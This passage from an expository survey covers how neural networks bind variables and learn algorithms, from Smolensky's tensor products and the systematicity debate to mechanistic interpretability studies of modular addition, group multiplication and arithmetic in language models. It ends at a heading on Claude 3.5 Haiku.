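This recovery is exact because the role vectors are at right angles. When they aren't, it can still be exact with adjusted extraction vectors, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Only two role vectors of two numbers each can meet this condition, so a third role would interfere with the first two. Smolensky counted this as an advantage because such a memory gets gradually worse as it fills up, while a set of fixed slots works perfectly until it runs out of room. He also showed that Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense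 network had used a version of the method, with speech sounds as fillers and the neighbouring sounds as roles.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, warned that a network that only ran symbolic programs on tensor product vectors would be as brittle as symbolic AI, so he still wanted the processing to use soft constraints.

Networks sometimes learn such representations without anyone building them in. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse short lists of digits. A tensor product representation closely approximated the vector in which a network stored the list. When the researchers fed this approximation to the part of the network that produces the output, the output was usually still correct. But for several well-known sentence encoders of the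 time, a model that ignored word order approximated the vectors almost as well as a tensor product representation did.

### Whether the parts do any work

In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. By their definition, one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if the first is physically present whenever the second is. The word "John" meets this condition in the written sentence "John loves Mary", because nobody can write the sentence without writing "John". But (1, 2) is not a Classical constituent of the vector (4, −2, 3, 1), because it appears nowhere in the vector until something extracts it. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a constituent that isn't physically present can't cause anything, so the constituents of a tensor product can't explain what the network does.

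The small example above shows a problem with this argument. Changing the signs of the second and fourth numbers in (4, −2, 3, 1) gives (4, 2, 3, −1), the vector for "Mary loves John". The same two sign changes swap the lover and the loved for any pair of names, including new ones. This operation responds to the structure of the sentence in the sense that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, without extracting John or Mary. David Chalmers reported something similar with trained networks in 1990. One network compressed sentences into vectors, and a second learned to turn the vector of an active sentence directly into the vector of its passive form, including for sentences it had not been trained on.

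Causes can also be defined by intervention. On the account that Millière and Buckner adopt from the philosophy of science, X causes Y if changing X while holding everything else fixed would change Y. To replace John with Bill as the lover, suppose Bill is (0, 5). Bill minus John is (−1, 3), and binding that difference to the lover role gives (−1, −1, 3, 3). Adding this to the original vector gives (3, −3, 6, 4), from which the extraction steps recover Bill as the lover and still Mary as the loved. On this account the filler of the lover role has its own effect on the answer, even though each of the four numbers depends on both names.

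Aydede argues in *Language of Thought* that whether the parts are physically laid out one after another is a detail of implementation, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had themselves said was irrelevant to the theory. On his view, a network counts as a Classical system if its representations have parts and its processes respond to them, however it stores those parts. So if Smolensky's networks worked as he claimed, they would support the second option in the dilemma, a conclusion neither side wanted.

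Fodor and McLaughlin had another objection, which none of this answers. They granted that Smolensky might wire a network so that it can represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent "Mary loves John". But he could equally wire one that links "John loves Mary" to some unrelated sentence in the same way, so the choice of architecture doesn't explain why minds are systematic.

But symbol systems have the same freedom. A database can have a "lover" column that accepts only John and a "loved" column that accepts only Mary. It stores structured symbols and processes them by rule, but it can't store "Mary loves John". To make it systematic, the designer has to add a rule that both columns accept the same names. Hadley noticed this symmetry and concluded that both kinds of theory can explain systematicity once they have the right additions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*,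 concludes that neither explains it, because both theories' additions are arbitrary. He compares them to the extra assumptions that Ptolemy's astronomy needed to match the movements of the planets.

Aizawa's standard is demanding, but his point about symbol systems seems right. If so, a trained network can contain variables without accepting every value in every place, and failing on some new combinations doesn't prove that it has no variables. A trained network also has a training history, which neither side could appeal to in the abstract debate of 1990. If training rewards reusing the same parts in many places, systematicity is no longer an accident of the wiring. Experiments can test whether training rewards such reuse in practice.

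### Tests on new combinations

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed the best-known test, SCAN, in 2018. It contains about 20,000 commands, such as "walk twice and jump", each paired with the correct sequence of actions, here WALK WALK JUMP. They trained recurrent networks on some commands and tested them on the rest.

When Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right. They then made the test harder by training the networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, along with a full range of commands using other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "look and run". A child who knew what "walk twice" means would know what to do on hearing "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right.

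The networks scored about 90 per cent on the same test with "turn left" instead of "jump". This is probably because turning left was also part of the answer to other training commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had practised producing it in many contexts. In a further test, networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions scored about 21 per cent at best on commands that needed more. These results fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of a network for which systematicity is optional.

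Later work made it less clear that the architecture caused these failures. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some nouns appear only as subjects in training and only as objects in the test, much like the "John loves Mary" example. Networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35 per cent on the new combinations. A year later, Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's score on these combinations from 35 to 81 per cent by changing details such as how it encodes word positions and when training stops. Because they added no symbolic machinery, their result implies that the training setup caused much of the original failure.

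In 2023, Lake and Baroni themselves got a standard transformer to do much better by changing how they trained it. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented language, a few worked examples and some new phrases to interpret. A word might mean "red circle" in one puzzle and "repeat three times" in the next, so memorising meanings doesn't help. The network has to infer the meanings from each puzzle's examples and recombine them.

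They gave one such puzzle to 25 people, whose answers matched the rules about 81 per cent of the time. The network's answers did so about 82 per cent of the time, and it made some of the same kinds of mistake. After similar training on SCAN, the network could put new words into familiar patterns, and it got more than 99 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. But it had not learned to extend the patterns, and it failed every item in the test with longer action sequences.

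Language models made SCAN obsolete as a challenge. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues tested an OpenAI model on the length test with only 14 worked examples in the prompt. It scored 16 per cent when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 99.7 per cent when they showed how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those first. The prompt supplied part of the rule, so the result shows that the model could apply a method of combination, but not that it would have found one on its own.

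By 2025, researchers were asking what makes networks generalise in this way, rather than whether they can. Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that increasing the data and network size was enough for ordinary networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as long as the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. In the networks that succeeded, a linear method could read the separate parts of the task from the activations. How well this method worked was also related to how often image generators failed to combine concepts they could draw separately. This supports the idea that training can make systematicity more than an accident, although its extent still depends on the data.

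As with the past tense, good scores don't show which mechanism a network uses. A network could pass every SCAN test with something like Smolensky's vectors, with separate slots, or with a mechanism nobody has thought of.

### Binding inside trained transformers

Several groups have since looked for the mechanism. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models keep track of facts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France. Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand." They found that the model's activation at "Alice" is roughly the sum of a vector for Alice and a second vector that acts as a tag. The activation at "France" contains a matching tag, while "Bob" and "Thailand" share a different one. To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the place whose tag matches hers.

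Feng and Steinhardt tested this by estimating the average difference between the two tags over many texts and using it to swap the tags on Alice and Bob. The model then answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although the names and countries had not changed. Tags estimated on one task also worked on others with different subject matter, as one would expect if they only record which items belong together.

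These tags are simpler than tensor products, because the model adds them to the fillers instead of multiplying. Addition would fail if the model stored everything in one vector, since John plus tag 1 plus Mary plus tag 2 is the same sum as John plus tag 2 plus Mary plus tag 1. It works in a transformer because each word has its own vector at its own position in the text. Transformers are therefore an easier case for Fodor and McLaughlin's definition than Smolensky's networks were. A representation of Alice is present at her position whenever the model represents where she lives, although the tag exists only as part of a sum.

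Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière (2025) studied a task closer to programming. They trained a small transformer on 17-line programs of assignments such as a = 5, b = a and c = b, then asked for the value of one variable. The answer could be up to four steps away, and the programs included other chains of assignments as distractions. The network first gave random numbers as answers. It then learned to favour values assigned near the start of the program, which was right a little over half the time. Finally it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99 per cent.

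Wu, Geiger and Millière patched activations between programs to trace how attention heads passed information from one line to the next. The network used its residual stream as a memory to look up what a variable stood for. This is probably the clearest case of a network learning to do what an interpreter does with variables. But the network was trained only on this task, and its mechanism for following chains was built on top of the earlier shortcut, which the network kept.

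Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in large language models trained on ordinary text, mainly a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They gave the models patterns such as "A B A", filled with random words, and had them complete a new example. They found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in early layers represent a word by its place in the pattern, for example as "the same as the first item", and largely drop its identity. Heads in the middle layers use these place markers to predict the next marker. Heads in later layers look up the word the marker stands for. Patching the heads' outputs changed the models' answers in the ways this account predicts, and removing the heads made the models worse at the task.

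Together these experiments answer the objection that constituents must have causal effects, at least for the tasks they cover. The researchers changed only one part of a representation, and the output changed as it would under a rule over variables. This brings these models closer to the second option in Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, and if Aydede is right, they already fit it.

But networks match a rule less closely as the tasks grow. Later in 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested nine language models on longer lists of facts like "Ann loves pie", followed by questions like "Who loves pie?" With short lists, the models mostly found the answer by its position in the list. With longer lists, this method became unreliable for items in the middle, and the models also relied on two other methods. One used the word "pie" to find Ann, and the other pointed to Ann directly. A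 description that combined all three methods predicted the models' output probabilities with about 95 per cent agreement.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that people know the rules of their language perfectly but apply them with limited memory, which is why more time, or a pencil and paper, improves performance. They might reply that language models also have an exact rule and too little memory to apply it. However, the errors in the middle of a long list follow from how the three methods interact, and the rule "return the name that goes with pie" does not predict them. On Smolensky's view, patterned errors of this kind show that a rule is an approximation. A researcher can treat the model as if it looked up a variable when the list is short, but with twenty names that description would give the wrong idea of where the model fails and why.

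## Modular addition, the best-understood learned algorithm

Large language models do so many things that researchers have explained only fragments of them. The strongest case for talking about algorithms in a network comes from a much smaller model that only adds two numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, where 10 + 5 gives 3 because the count starts again after 12. Modulo 113, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

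Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, and worked out how it reaches its answers. The network takes a and b as input and scores every number from 0 to 112 as a possible answer. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and kept the rest to test whether it could add pairs it had not been trained on.

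### Memorising first, generalising later

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so at this stage it had only memorised. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands more passes through the training data, then rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) lists several later studies that found it in networks other than transformers, although some researchers had suspected that only transformers did it.

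The jump probably comes from weight decay, a part of training that keeps pulling every weight towards zero. A better fit to the training data can't explain it, because the network already fitted that data before the jump. The networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure. The delay before generalising disappeared when there were enough training pairs.

### Adding numbers as angles

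According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn, so the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. It then finds the angle for a + b with two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

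Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The score is largest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, since a full turn of the circle leads back to the same place.

Take 60 + 70 at frequency 14, which is one of those the network used. Each step is about 44.6°. After whole turns are removed, 60 sits at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.914 and 0.405 for 60, and −0.468 and −0.884 for 70. The identities give:

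- cosine of the sum: (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) ≈ 0.786
- sine of the sum: (0.405)(−0.468) + (−0.914)(−0.884) ≈ 0.619

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is where 17 sits, so 17 gets the maximum score of 1.

But 9 and 25 are only 3.2° away from 17 on this circle, and both score 0.998. One frequency is enough to put the right answer first, but by so little that a small error anywhere in the network could change the order. Very large weights could widen the gap, but weight decay penalizes them. Adding other frequencies widens it without such large weights. At frequency 35, for example, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 33, would score about 2.6.

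### The evidence for this account

Nanda and colleagues checked each stage of the network separately. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the vectors that represent the input numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any significant degree, and the later stages used five of those. They could approximate 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP block, each with a short formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. They could also read the predicted cosines and sines of a + b from the block's activations, with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance explained. The formula for the final scores explained 95 per cent of their variance.

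All this shows that the quantities are present. To show that the network uses them, Nanda and colleagues changed parts of it and measured the loss, the error that training reduces.

| Change to the network | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the formulas | Up 3%, with no change in accuracy |
| Keep only the terms for the cosine and sine of a + b in the MLP block | Down 77% |
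| Delete one of the five frequencies from the scores | Large increase |
| Delete any other frequency from the scores | No harm |
| Delete everything except the five frequencies from the scores | Down 70% |

The original loss was only 0.00000024, so the percentages describe very small changes. Even so, the network got slightly better when the supposed noise was removed, and if the account were wrong, the removal would probably have discarded something useful. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

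The same deletions show what happens during grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised without using them. Over the next 8,000, it came to depend on them, even for pairs it had already memorised, but its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. The network started getting unseen pairs right only when weight decay then removed the memorised answers. The sudden change in behaviour therefore followed a gradual one inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. However, the measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they couldn't have predicted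 when the jump would come.

This network fits most of the assumptions behind the program metaphor. It has variables that researchers can read, most of its neurons divide into groups by frequency, and a few lines of trigonometry describe nearly all of its behaviour. It also applies the same operation to pairs that were not in its training data. One small network trained on one task is weak evidence about deep learning as a whole, especially when the task has a neat mathematical solution, but some people take it as a sign that deep learning in general works by finding programs.

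The explanation also had a gap. The identities require the network to multiply cosines and sines, but an MLP block only adds its inputs and applies ReLU. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues pointed out that Nanda and colleagues had shown what this block outputs without explaining how the block computes it. They propose that the block does something like numerical integration, in which each neuron contributes one thin rectangle and the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. If they are right, "uses trigonometric identities" correctly describes the block's output but is a poor description of how the block computes it.

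### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure above the Clock and argues that similar networks often use a different one. For addition modulo 59, the paper compares a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it could only add the vectors for a and b.

In the procedure called the Pizza, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 8 and 8 is 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and all three halfway points lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the pair of opposite "pizza slices" that contains the halfway point. It can do this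 using only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU.

This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, where p is the modulus, and this factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

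Zhong and colleagues looked for this factor in the scores for right answers. The scores depended heavily on the distance between a and b in the constant-attention network, and much less in the standard one. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. They also measured how a small change to the vector for a or for b affected a score. A network that only adds the two vectors should respond identically to both changes, whereas one that multiplies them generally shouldn't. The similarity between the two responses was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in the standard one.

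Using several frequencies also helps the network compensate for the blind spots. The constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at levels between constant and standard. Networks were more likely to use the Clock when they had more attention, and wider networks needed more attention to switch to it. Some networks may have used one procedure on some circles and the other on the rest. These results cover only networks whose number vectors form clean circles, which made up 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task and about 10 per cent of the deeper ones. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later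 work, so even modular addition is well understood only for a selected group of networks.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza really differ

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both procedures are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says, for example, that you can identify a number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. 113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to use this way, but each frequency can still narrow the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. In the example above, frequency 14 leaves 9, 17 and 25 as strong candidates, and frequency 35 rules out 9 and 25.

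McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate right answers from wrong ones by a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. In trained networks of several designs, they found that the number of frequencies grew at about the same rate. In their view, a Clock and a Pizza differ the way two breadth-first search programs do when they store the list of nodes to visit differently.

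In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons. If attention had already added the angles, as the Clock requires, the inputs for one frequency would form a circle with one point for each possible sum. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock, they found a filled disc instead, almost identical to the one in a published Pizza. They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, it was usually a pair in which a and b were close together. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

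This is good evidence that attention doesn't do the multiplication that Zhong and colleagues thought set the Clock apart, but the differences they measured in the networks' responses and outputs remain. Both sets of measurements can be correct, because one team compared the finished scores and the other compared an intermediate stage. Most of what Nanda and colleagues established also still holds, because both accounts share the circles, the frequencies and the form of the final scores, at least approximately. The dispute is over the middle of the network, where Nanda and colleagues' explanation had a gap.

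Researchers have no agreed test for whether two networks run the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) proposed one that doesn't require stating the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the activations of one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other network's variants. They tried this on transformers built to run six known procedures, four that sort and two that count, for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This measure treats "the same algorithm" as a matter of degree, which would suit a comparison of the Clock and the Pizza.

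### The dispute over group multiplication

A sharper disagreement arose over a related task, group multiplication. A deck of five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and one rearrangement followed by another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a system like this a group and call the combining operation multiplication. Addition modulo 113 is a simpler example.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine such rearrangements and proposed a general version of the trigonometric algorithm. Each rearrangement can be represented by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices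 are rotations of a circle, and the comparison gives the cosine score that Nanda and colleagues found.

In the network they studied most closely, two sets of matrices accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the scores. Deleting the part of the activations that carried the main matrix product made the network do worse than chance. But this product explained only 11 per cent of the variance in the neurons that were supposed to compute it. Different training runs also used different sets of matrices, so even on this account the networks shared only a general method.

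Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts rearrangements into a few classes, called cosets, and has nearly the same value for every member of a class. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the fifth card to second place.

Suppose the network has to combine two rearrangements of five cards. The combination moves the fifth card to the top if the first rearrangement moves it to some place x and the second moves the card in place x to the top. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers, one that depends on where the first rearrangement puts the fifth card and one that depends on which place the second takes the top card from. If the numbers for matching places are opposites, such as 2 and −2, the sum is zero exactly when the combination puts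 the fifth card on top. When the sum isn't zero, the neuron can fire, which counts against every answer that puts the fifth card on top. Together, 25 such checks, one for each pairing of a card with a place, identify the answer.

If this account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because when the numbers don't cancel, their sum can be negative, and ReLU loses that information by turning it into zero. The replacement did reduce the loss. As the account also predicts, reversing the signs of both inputs made no difference, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce scores that correlate with the matrix formula, so the scores Chughtai and colleagues had measured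 fitted both accounts.

### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each side had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices also rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. In the most common case for five cards, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of these vectors, and it adds up the neurons' contributions to get its score. A neuron built from such a set has both the matrix property that Chughtai and colleagues reported and the coset property that Stander and colleagues reported.

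This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks used one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled the researchers. The more common matrices need only 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the others need 10 vectors, and so 100 neurons.

To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a compact proof, using a method that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. A program first uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others there. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 3 points in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must also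 be right. A false explanation makes the guarantee weak rather than false, because the real network will differ too much from the idealised one. The calculation must also be faster than trying every input, and an explanation makes that possible only if it is simpler than the network.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on the five-card task. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially always right. The calculation based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4 per cent on average. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and zero for the rest. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for every network.

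A guarantee of zero doesn't prove an explanation false, because the result depends on how researchers turn an informal explanation into a calculation. Wu and colleagues conceded that their choices may have been too pessimistic about cosets. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. Those interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results support it only weakly.

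The dispute over the neurons is therefore largely settled, but there is still no complete explanation of how all these networks work. Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from their account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. These networks also solved the task, and their neurons had the properties that both earlier teams had taken as evidence for their algorithms. Until the proofs failed, Wu and colleagues didn't know that their understanding of these networks was incomplete.

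## Whether language models learn algorithms or many rules of thumb

The networks that learned modular addition were small, and weight decay pushed them towards a compact solution. Some AI researchers think deep learning in general is a practical way of searching for short programs that explain the data. They therefore expect large language models to contain programs too, even if nobody can read them yet. Ordinary addition is a good test case because people already know short programs for it.

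### Deep learning as a search for short programs

The argument starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method runs every possible program, discards those whose output conflicts with the data so far, and predicts what comes next from a weighted average of the rest. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so one that is 10 bits shorter than another counts about 1,000 times as much. For the sequence 010101…, the program "repeat 01" soon has far more weight than programs that store the digits one by one, because those get longer with every digit. The method's total error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on the length of that predictor's program. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and even approximations take exponentially long.

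Supporters think gradient descent reaches similar solutions in a different way. Apart from modular addition and the circuits in InceptionV1, their evidence is indirect. Mathematicians have proved that the number of parameters needed to approximate arbitrary smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For one class of functions, an error below 0.1 takes roughly 10^d parameters for d inputs, and a large image has about a million inputs. Networks of practical size can classify images, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Supporters think it is the structure of a program, in which simple steps build on each other. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, in which the same kind of network could memorise random labels for images but generalised well when the labels were real. A preference for short programs would explain this,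 since a short program can produce the real labels but not the random ones.

These facts fit the hypothesis but also fit weaker ones. A method with only a bias toward smooth functions would also generalise from real labels but not from random ones.

Supporters use "program" to mean anything built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. The pieces can work on continuous values, but a lookup table indexed by the whole input doesn't count. This definition is hard to apply to a transformer. Each MLP neuron in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, takes all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream as input. It counts as using few inputs only if a few features can summarise those numbers.

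Supporters concede that large parts of the theory are missing. Programs are discrete but weights are continuous, so one can gradually change the weights of a network that has some subroutine into those of a network that lacks it, with no obvious point at which the program changes. Nobody has explained how gradient descent could favour short programs when program length appears nowhere in the loss, or how it finds them so quickly. Supporters also accept that results as clean as those for modular addition are rare, but they blame the tools rather than the networks. They may be right, but then failing to find a program hardly counts against the hypothesis, even though finding one supports it.

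A specialist in program synthesis objected to the use of that name, which in the field covers techniques for searching restricted sets of programs, including by brute force. The specialist had less trouble with the substance, and asked what else networks could be doing if not finding fairly simple solutions with shared parts. But the specialist expected networks to be only about as modular as living things, or as programs that computers evolve through mutation and selection, which are mostly divided into parts but have a lot of odd and fragile coupling between them. This more modest view is easier to test. It predicts that interfering with one part will usually have the expected effect but will sometimes do something strange.

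### Turning small networks into Python

If networks contain programs, it should be possible to extract some of them. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one item in a list to the next. For each task, they looked for the smallest network that got every test case right, then simplified its weights without reducing its accuracy. They checked whether the hidden states fell into separate clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers. If the states did, a table of transitions between clusters described the whole network. Software then looked for the simplest formulas that reproduced the table and wrote them in Python.

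In a network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. The program that Michaud and colleagues extracted from the network was the ripple-carry adder, the binary version of the method children learn at school. They then verified that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test data.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write the code from examples alone, solved 30. Some of the method's failures came from noise in the hidden states, and many of these were nearly correct. Others occurred because the networks had no separate states to find. For example, the networks used a continuously varying quantity to work out which digit had appeared most often so far.

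A success rate of about half is weaker support for the program metaphor than it seems, because the conditions favoured that metaphor. The tasks were simple, and the researchers had dropped any that the networks failed to learn perfectly. When a cluster could represent different bits, the software chose the interpretation that gave the shortest program.

Even a correct program can be hard to read. One method extracted code from a network that added up the last five numbers in a list. The code had five variables that started at values such as 198 and 483 and mixed with each other at every step. After the researchers simplified the network's weights, the method produced code that just stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs behave identically, so researchers can extract correct code from a network and still not understand it.

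### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models trained on ordinary text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from problems with other answers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model computed the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score the model gave the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

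Most of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. One fired for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the answer left a particular remainder after division by some number. For 226 − 68, many rules each add a little to the score for 158, and together they give 158 the highest score, though no single rule is enough. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule, counting an overlap of more than 60 per cent as a match.

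To test the rules, the researchers deleted all the neurons that implemented a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems the rule applied to, and usually fell less on other problems. With no neurons deleted, the problems the model got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than the problems it got right, so a lack of rules did not cause its mistakes. But the applicable neurons gave the right answer less support on the problems it got wrong.

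The 96 per cent figure measures how well the model does with only the circuit's components running, so it would be the same if those components did something other than follow rules. The evidence that they follow rules comes from the deletions, which are less precise.

A follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), found that three Llama 3 models each use a core set of these neurons for symbolic problems, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions. This suggests that the model uses the same neurons in each format, but it doesn't show how they work. The neurons are in layers where the answer is already starting to appear, so the copied activations may have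 contained the answer itself.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied nearly the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and concluded that the models add using a version of the Clock, the procedure Nanda and colleagues had proposed for modular addition. In this account, a model represents a number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines the number's position along a line with its positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

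The sum 36 + 59 is an example. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. The angles add up to 1.5 turns, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles add up to 0.95 of a turn, which is the position of both 95 and 195, but these two numbers are at different points on the line.

They tested this mainly in GPT-J, which got 80.5 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100 right. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, then patched in the activation for the original first number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 points. Patching in only the part of the activation that fitted the helix raised it by 7.21 points, or 86 per cent as much. Using a polynomial fit of the same size instead raised it by 3.09. GPT-J needed only 1 per cent of its neurons to solve 80 per cent of the problems.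 Replacing the inputs to those neurons with formulas based on the helix kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance.

The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where a general-purpose compression of the activations preserved more. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum. That step would make the procedure a Clock, and Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition had a gap there too. So there is stronger evidence that GPT-J represents numbers on a helix than that it uses trigonometry to add them.

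### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

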